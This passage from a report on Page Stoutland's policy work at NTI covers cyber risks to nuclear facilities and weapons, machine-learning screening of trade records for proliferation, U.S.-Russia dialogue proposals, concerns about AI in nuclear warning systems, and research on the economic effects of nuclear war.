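The paper acknowledged that these ideas were not new. It predicted that they would reduce the risk "dramatically" but gave no estimate, and it said that in most cases no one could yet quantify the risk. It listed 23 publicly known incidents since 1990, of which 11 were deliberate acts, seven were accidents and five had unknown causes. More than half of the deliberate acts were espionage or data theft. Only one deliberate act, the Stuxnet virus, destroyed equipment. It ruined nearly 1,000 of the 9,000 centrifuges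 at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, which had no connection to the internet. Attackers can clearly get into nuclear facilities, but these cases are a weak basis for predicting how often they will cause a release of radiation.

An active defense also needs people who understand both computer security and reactors. Most of them were in North America, Europe and Russia. Stoutland told NTI that the shortage was worst in countries without long experience of running nuclear facilities, and that NTI created the Cyber-Nuclear Forum so experts could share what they had learned and ask one another for help. NTI's *Cyber-Nuclear Forum* describes invitation-only meetings of up to 40 people. Participants discussed topics such as recruiting and keeping staff and managing suppliers, according to NTI's *A Global Initiative to Protect Nuclear Facilities from Cyberattacks* (2021).

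Stoutland had become a consultant to NTI by the time he organized the seventh meeting. Nearly 40 experts from more than 14 countries attended the eighth in January 2024, where they discussed how plants might use artificial intelligence. After hosting the Forum for five years, NTI handed it over to WINS. There is little public evidence of the Forum's effect, mainly comments from unnamed participants, one of whom said they had taken home ideas for solving problems at work. But several nuclear operators helped pay for the Forum, which suggests they found it useful.

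### Finding illicit trade in public data

Stoutland worried about digital technology's effect on nuclear security, but he also saw a use for the data it produced. He told NTI about a new project that used large amounts of public data to monitor, and perhaps even verify, nuclear nonproliferation agreements. NTI worked with the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), a nonprofit that uses such data to investigate conflict and security. C4ADS handled the data and engineering, and NTI provided the nuclear expertise.

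*Signals in the Noise* (2021), by Jason Arterburn of C4ADS, Erin Dumbacher of NTI, and Stoutland, described the results of two years' work. A country that cannot make everything it needs for a nuclear weapon has to buy parts abroad, often through front companies. These companies hide their purpose, but they use ordinary shipping, which leaves records. The project used bills of lading, which name the sender and recipient of each shipment.

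Searching these records for controlled products turned up few new suspects, because the product categories in trade data are too broad. The analysts had more success tracing companies' trading partners. They began with companies that governments had already linked to a nuclear program, found their foreign suppliers, and then looked for those suppliers' other customers in the same country. C4ADS applied this method to Pakistan in *Trick of the Trade*, a 2020 report that NTI's *Detecting Proliferation Risks through Public Data* also describes. Starting from 55 known entities, it identified 3,080 new ones of concern. During the research, the US government put at least six of the companies that C4ADS considered especially risky on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them.

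This took a lot of work, so the team turned to machine learning. The same company can appear under many spellings, so Arterburn and colleagues trained a random forest model to recognize known companies by their addresses, trading partners and goods as well as their names. It found up to twice as many of their shipments as a conventional search. In one test it flagged 46 of 6,179 new shipments. Analysts checked those 46 in about an hour and found two false matches.

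Two errors in 46 is a good result, and unlike a false alarm in Livermore's cargo screening, each error took up only a minute or two of an analyst's reading time. But this model only recognizes companies already under suspicion and performs poorly at finding new ones.

For that, the team used an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and then reconstruct it. The engineers trained it on all the shipments except those of companies with reported links to a weapons program, so it learned to reproduce normal trade accurately and made larger errors on unfamiliar trade. They then ran it on all the records and ranked the shipments by error size. Analysts looked at unknown shipments whose errors were similar to those of known high-risk ones.

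The analysis produced 50 new leads from 4.3 million rows of data. One was a company about 30 minutes from a laboratory and enrichment facility with known ties to a nuclear weapons program. The company had imported lathes, valves, heat exchangers and measuring devices, but the analysts found no trace of its business online or in corporate registries. They had missed it before because it had no recorded trade with any known suspect. The US government later took action against two of its suppliers.

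At least four companies that the autoencoder had flagged were also added to the Entity List during the project. That supports the method, but it leaves most of the 50 leads unconfirmed, and Arterburn and colleagues do not report how many turned out to be false. A shipment can be unusual for innocent reasons, and trade records are too vague to show whether a particular lathe or valve is a controlled type, so an expert has to investigate each lead. The model could also have missed suspicious companies, because its "normal" training data may have included undiscovered front companies whose trade it learned to treat as ordinary.

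The paper suggested that proliferators might one day be unable to escape detection. It also acknowledged that governments could restrict access to trade records or remove details from them, and left these countermeasures for later study. NTI now lists the effort among its past projects.

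## Cyber threats to nuclear weapons, artificial intelligence and later roles

Stoutland told NTI that his team had once assessed how several new technologies might affect nuclear security, and that cyber technology ranked near the top. A cyberattack is a deliberate act to alter, disrupt, deceive, degrade or destroy computer systems or the information in them. The team worried about cyberattacks on power plants, nuclear weapons, and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 consists of the sensors, networks and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and order or withhold nuclear use.

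In 2016 NTI convened a Cyber-Nuclear Weapons Study Group. Its chairs were Sam Nunn; Ernest Moniz, who had been Stoutland's under secretary in 2000; and Des Browne, a former British defense secretary. The 30 members included Eugene Habiger, a retired general who had commanded US strategic nuclear forces, and Richard Clarke, who Stoutland had once told Congress was the right person to coordinate research on chemical and biological defense. Ten of the 30 members had NTI affiliations, as did all three chairs, so the group was not independent of NTI.

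The group met in September 2016 and agreed that the threat deserved concern. It met again in June 2017 and analyzed four scenarios. That October, Stoutland wrote about the subject in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He acknowledged that countries give the security of these systems the highest priority, but warned that "a successful cyberattack is possible and could be catastrophic", according to NTI.

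The group's report appeared in September 2018. Stoutland wrote it with Samantha Pitts-Kiefer, a lawyer who directed NTI's work on nuclear policy. The members commented on a draft but, according to a notice at the front of the report, did not necessarily agree with every part of it.

### The four scenarios

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer (2018) acknowledged in *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* that no one had publicly disclosed a cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system, so they relied on accidents and attacks against other targets as evidence. The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, because both attacker and victim have reasons to keep quiet. Chatham House, a London research institute, mentioned reports that the United States had infiltrated parts of North Korea's missile systems.

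The first scenario is a false warning during a crisis with Russia. Screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks, show many incoming missiles. The president has minutes to choose between launching a counterattack and risking the loss of much of the US arsenal. An attacker might have tampered with the infrared sensors that detect missile plumes, or fed false alerts into the computers. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer thought the most plausible culprit was a third party or a non-state group. A state planning a nuclear attack would be more likely to blind the warning system than to set it off.

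Similar false alarms had already happened by accident. In 1980 a faulty computer chip made US warning systems show missiles heading for the United States. In 1983 a Soviet satellite registered sunlight reflected off clouds as five missiles. People recognized both errors in time. According to Laicie Heeley's podcast *Can You Hack a Nuke?*, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 doubted the alarm because five missiles seemed too few and ground radar showed nothing. A deliberate deception could be harder to spot, because a competent attacker would try to avoid both clues.

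In the second scenario, Russian commanders receive an unlikely warning of attack and cannot reach their American counterparts to check it. An attacker could also cut the links between a president and the military, or between launch crews and their missiles. In 2010 the Air Force lost contact with 50 nuclear-armed missiles in Wyoming for about 45 minutes because of a hardware failure. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer wrote that a cyberattack could have had the same effect. They also cited a 2015 attack on a Ukrainian power company that blocked its customer phone lines, and the worm that had reached the Davis-Besse nuclear plant.

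The Wyoming case is less alarming than it first appears. Officials said they could still have launched the missiles through backup systems, and the United States had about 400 other land-based missiles working normally, as Heeley notes. An attacker would have had to disable the backups too. The Ukrainian phone lines and the power plant were also much easier targets than a military network built to survive a nuclear war.

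In the third scenario, an adversary slips malicious code into a component before it is installed in a weapon or delivery system. The code might disable the weapon, but its discovery in a crisis could be just as dangerous, because leaders would not know how far the problem extended or what the adversary intended. Even a false claim to have planted such code could work if it was believable. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer offered no example from a nuclear weapon, but they cited a 2016 Air Force workshop where industry speakers said that attackers could compromise the defense supply chain, and an NNSA warning about the agency's growing reliance on foreign parts.

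Soon after the report came out, Stoutland wrote about a Bloomberg story that China had altered tiny chips to gain control of computers used by American companies. He noted that the companies strongly denied the story, but he still used it to support the report's assumptions. The SolarWinds attack of 2020 is a better example. Hackers hid malicious code in a software company's update, which went out to customers including the NNSA, and stole information for months before anyone noticed. The attack shows that hackers can reach a nuclear weapons agency through a supplier, though stealing information is very different from sabotaging a warhead.

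The fourth scenario concerns theft. During unrest in a European country that hosts American nuclear weapons, the security systems at a base go down, and weeks later a weapon is found to be missing. The main evidence is the attempted coup in Turkey in 2016. Someone cut the power to Incirlik Air Base, where the United States stored nuclear weapons, and the Turkish authorities detained the base commander on suspicion of involvement. The episode shows that a host country can suddenly become unsafe, but it is weak evidence about hacking, since no cyberattack was involved and no weapon went missing. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer considered a forged launch order less credible than the other dangers, but thought the risk might grow.

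### The case for more time to decide

They argue that no one can assume a digital system has not been compromised. The armed forces periodically upgrade weapons and delivery systems with new digital parts, many of which come from factories without special security. The systems also depend on things that defense officials do not control, such as the electric grid, and an insider can introduce malicious code by accident or on purpose.

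Better security helps but cannot restore full confidence. In 2013 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Defense Department, concluded that the United States could not be confident its critical computer systems would work if a sophisticated opponent attacked them. The board knew of no technical approach that would protect the department completely.

If leaders can never be sure that a warning is real, the danger depends on how quickly they must act on it. The United States kept nearly 1,000 nuclear weapons ready to launch within minutes. Its land-based missiles are vulnerable in their silos, which pressures a president to fire them before an attack arrives, and no one can recall a missile after launch. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer concluded that giving leaders more time to decide, possibly by changing the weapons' alert status, "may be the only way to compensate" for the cyber threat.

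This is the most persuasive part of the report, partly because it does not depend on how likely a cyberattack is. An accidental false alarm creates the same pressure, and more time would help in either case. But if the warning is real, the missiles may be destroyed while the president waits. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer wanted the military to find options that would preserve the ability to respond, but did not specify any.

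The Trump administration had been more reassuring in its Nuclear Posture Review of February 2018, which acknowledged that adversaries were developing cyber weapons against military networks but described the NC3 system as "assured and effective". Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer replied that this could be true only at a single point in time. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the relevant tests are secret, but the best public evidence supports the skeptics. According to *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Modernization* (Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2020), GAO reported in 2018 that testers had found serious vulnerabilities in major weapons systems that program officials believed to be secure. However, GAO was describing weapons in general, and nuclear command systems may be better protected.

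Remote access is also difficult. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (2019), the political scientist Jon Lindsay agreed that states have reasons to break into one another's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, both to spy in peacetime and to disable weapons in war. He thought most nuclear-armed states had some ability to do so, but stressed the practical difficulties.

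The report also proposed an international norm against cyberattacks on nuclear systems. Countries would struggle to agree on what was off limits, because the same satellites often serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer admitted that even an agreed ban would be "essentially impossible to verify". They still saw some value in it because, if states had promised not to attack such systems, a victim could more readily assume that an attacker was not a state and would be less likely to retaliate against a rival. However, a state could break its promise and rely on the same assumption to hide its role.

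The members disagreed about one way to gain time, which they called "decide under attack". After a warning, the president would order a nuclear response to take effect after a set period, such as 10 hours, and perhaps only if the attack was confirmed and the attacker identified. Supporters said this would leave time to cancel the order if the warning was false, while an enemy would still expect retaliation.

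Opponents feared that a president might give a delayed order too easily and that the military might fail to reverse it. They also worried that another country might strike first if news of the order leaked, and that the order might take effect after the president was incapacitated, with no one left to choose a response in proportion to the actual attack. The group agreed that leaders needed more time but not on how to provide it. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer called for more study.

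### Talks with Russian experts

The report recommended starting with Russia, and NTI presented the findings in Moscow. In *Nuclear Weapons Vulnerable To Cyber Threats*, a Russian commentary on the report, Yevgeny Pedanov quoted Stoutland as saying that any system with a digital component was vulnerable. Conversations in Moscow in 2019 led to a Track 2 dialogue, in which non-government experts discuss issues their governments may later take up. NTI organized it with the Moscow-based Institute for U.S. and Canadian Studies, according to NTI's *U.S.-Russia Cyber-Nuclear Weapons Dialogue*.

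The sessions took place online in 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic. The ten Russian participants included Viktor Esin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces. Stoutland was one of nine from the United States and Britain. NTI's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023) made six proposals to both governments:

- Do not interfere with nuclear weapons or the systems that support them.
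- Look for ways to separate nuclear systems from conventional ones.
- Keep improving the cybersecurity of nuclear systems, including through "fail-safe" reviews of what would happen if a part failed.
- Communicate more during crises, for example by using the existing cyber hotline within hours of an incident.
- Require the same officials who can order a nuclear strike to approve any cyber operation that could disrupt another country's nuclear deterrent.
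- Stop threatening nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks.

The first proposal covers espionage as well as sabotage, because a victim who finds an intruder may not be able to tell spying from sabotage. NTI suggested that neither side would lose much by giving up this kind of spying. Lindsay's account of the incentives makes that doubtful, and governments that value the intelligence may not want to give it up. The last proposal has a large gap, because NTI accepted that countries might keep the option of nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack that severely damaged their NC3, which is the kind of attack most likely to start a nuclear war.

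The participants also wanted to revive an idea from 2000, when the American and Russian presidents agreed to open a center in Moscow for sharing data on missile launches. The center never opened because of disputes over taxes, liability and US missile defense. NTI proposed a virtual center that China and others could join.

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, soon after the talks ended. NTI did not publish the proposals until September 2023, with a foreword by Nunn, Moniz and Stoutland. They admitted that it was "far from a propitious time" to suggest new subjects for talks between the two governments, but thought the war had made the questions more urgent. Because there was so little trust, they put more weight on steps that each country could take alone. NTI also noted that events in Ukraine called into question the two countries' earlier agreement not to attack critical civilian infrastructure.

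The fail-safe review, which needs no agreement with Russia, made the most progress. Nunn and Moniz had campaigned for one in the United States, and Congress required it in the defense authorization law for fiscal 2022. The Biden administration announced it in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Stoutland told Heeley that the aim was to make sure a computer failure could not lead to the accidental use of a nuclear weapon. He wanted every nuclear-armed country to conduct such a review, even if it kept the results secret.

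### Artificial intelligence in nuclear systems

Stoutland has published little on artificial intelligence (AI), apart from the work on trade records. He discusses it most fully in the November 2020 report on modernizing US nuclear forces, written with Erin Dumbacher two years before ChatGPT appeared. They used public budget documents and 17 interviews to examine 46 programs. Of these, 41 involved new digital components or upgrades, and 11 involved automation or machine learning. The count leaves out many command and control projects because the budgets did not list them separately, so it may miss some of the most sensitive uses.

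The uses varied widely in risk. An automatic switch for backup power at missile sites is low-risk because it does one simple job and its failure would not affect launch controls. FORGE, at the high-risk end, is a ground system that would use machine learning to process data from early-warning satellites. Its supporters said faster processing could give the president more time to decide, which Stoutland had called for in 2018.

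Dumbacher and Stoutland worried that machine learning was "fragile". Small changes in the data could produce the wrong answer, a system trained under one set of conditions might fail under others, and an adversary could feed it data designed to cause errors. People often could not tell how a system reached a decision. An unexplained false alarm might be catastrophic, and any unexplained alarm could use up the minutes that faster processing had saved.

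Dumbacher and Stoutland found no sign that the United States was considering a "Dead Hand", a system that could launch nuclear weapons without a human decision. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's AI center, had said that nuclear command and control was the one area where he hesitated to use AI. But the budget requests included limited roles for machine learning in nuclear command, control and communications. Dumbacher and Stoutland wanted independent testers to confirm that each new digital system met minimum security and reliability standards before it entered service. They also asked at what point a human should check a computer's reading of radar data.

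In 2021 NTI asked Stoutland whether governments, military leaders and nuclear operators were prepared for fast-moving technologies such as AI. "In short, no," he answered. He said the technology was developing so quickly that organizations struggled to adapt, and that governments tended to be slower than companies, at least at first. He thought it was possible to get ahead of the risks to nuclear weapons and facilities if people were strategic about it. That would mean securing the supply chain, which would be difficult and expensive, and perhaps using analog equipment in some places. He did not present either measure as a specific remedy for AI.

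By 2023 he was also concerned about disinformation. He told Heeley that AI can imitate a person's voice and picture. Such fakes might not lead directly to nuclear use, but they could distort what senior leaders see and change their decisions. Better security for warning systems would not solve this problem, because false information could reach a leader by other routes. He added that the leader might be Kim Jong Un, whose systems the United States cannot secure.

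In November 2024 presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement does not cover the warning and planning software that Dumbacher and Stoutland described, which can influence a decision without making it. NTI now says that AI is entering nuclear systems before the necessary safeguards are in place, and wants all nuclear-armed countries to conduct fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. It also published a report by Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) on AI and other new technologies in nuclear security, in which they thank Stoutland for his "expert input".

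### Consultant and economic work

Stoutland was already a consultant to NTI when the proposals from the Russian dialogue came out and when he appeared in a July 2023 episode of Heeley's podcast, *Things That Go Boom*. His main later publication is on the economic damage from nuclear weapons. In *Global Nuclear Effects*, Stoutland, Jaworek and Williams (2025) reviewed decades of research and argued that the damage would probably spread much further than earlier estimates suggested.

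Researchers published more than 30 studies of the economics of nuclear war between the 1950s and the 1980s, and most of the studies predicted an eventual recovery. A 1973 study calculated that US output could return to 80 percent of its earlier level within nine years of an attack with 500 megatons, equal to tens of thousands of Hiroshima bombs. Most of these studies assumed that property rights, laws and markets would keep working. In 1987, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modeled how the collapse of one industry would affect others. They found that an attack on energy supplies with less than 1 percent of the US arsenal could cause most Americans to starve and leave the survivors in "near-medieval" conditions for decades.

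Stoutland and colleagues noted that these studies mostly predated the internet and modern supply chains and dealt with large attacks on a single country. About 70 percent of international trade now involves supply chains that cross several countries, and major financial centers such as New York, London and Shanghai are in nuclear-armed states. Little research covers a smaller nuclear attack or its effects on countries that were not hit.

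Stoutland and colleagues cited the ship that blocked the Suez Canal, the COVID-19 pandemic and the Fukushima nuclear accident as evidence that local shocks spread. These examples make worldwide disruption from even one nuclear weapon plausible, but they are weaker evidence of lasting collapse, since the world economy survived all three. Stoutland and colleagues also acknowledged that digital infrastructure has become more widely distributed, with more backups, which could make it more resilient.

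The paper came out in October 2025. In November, Shaw and colleagues still listed Stoutland as an NTI colleague, so he probably became a "former consultant" after that.
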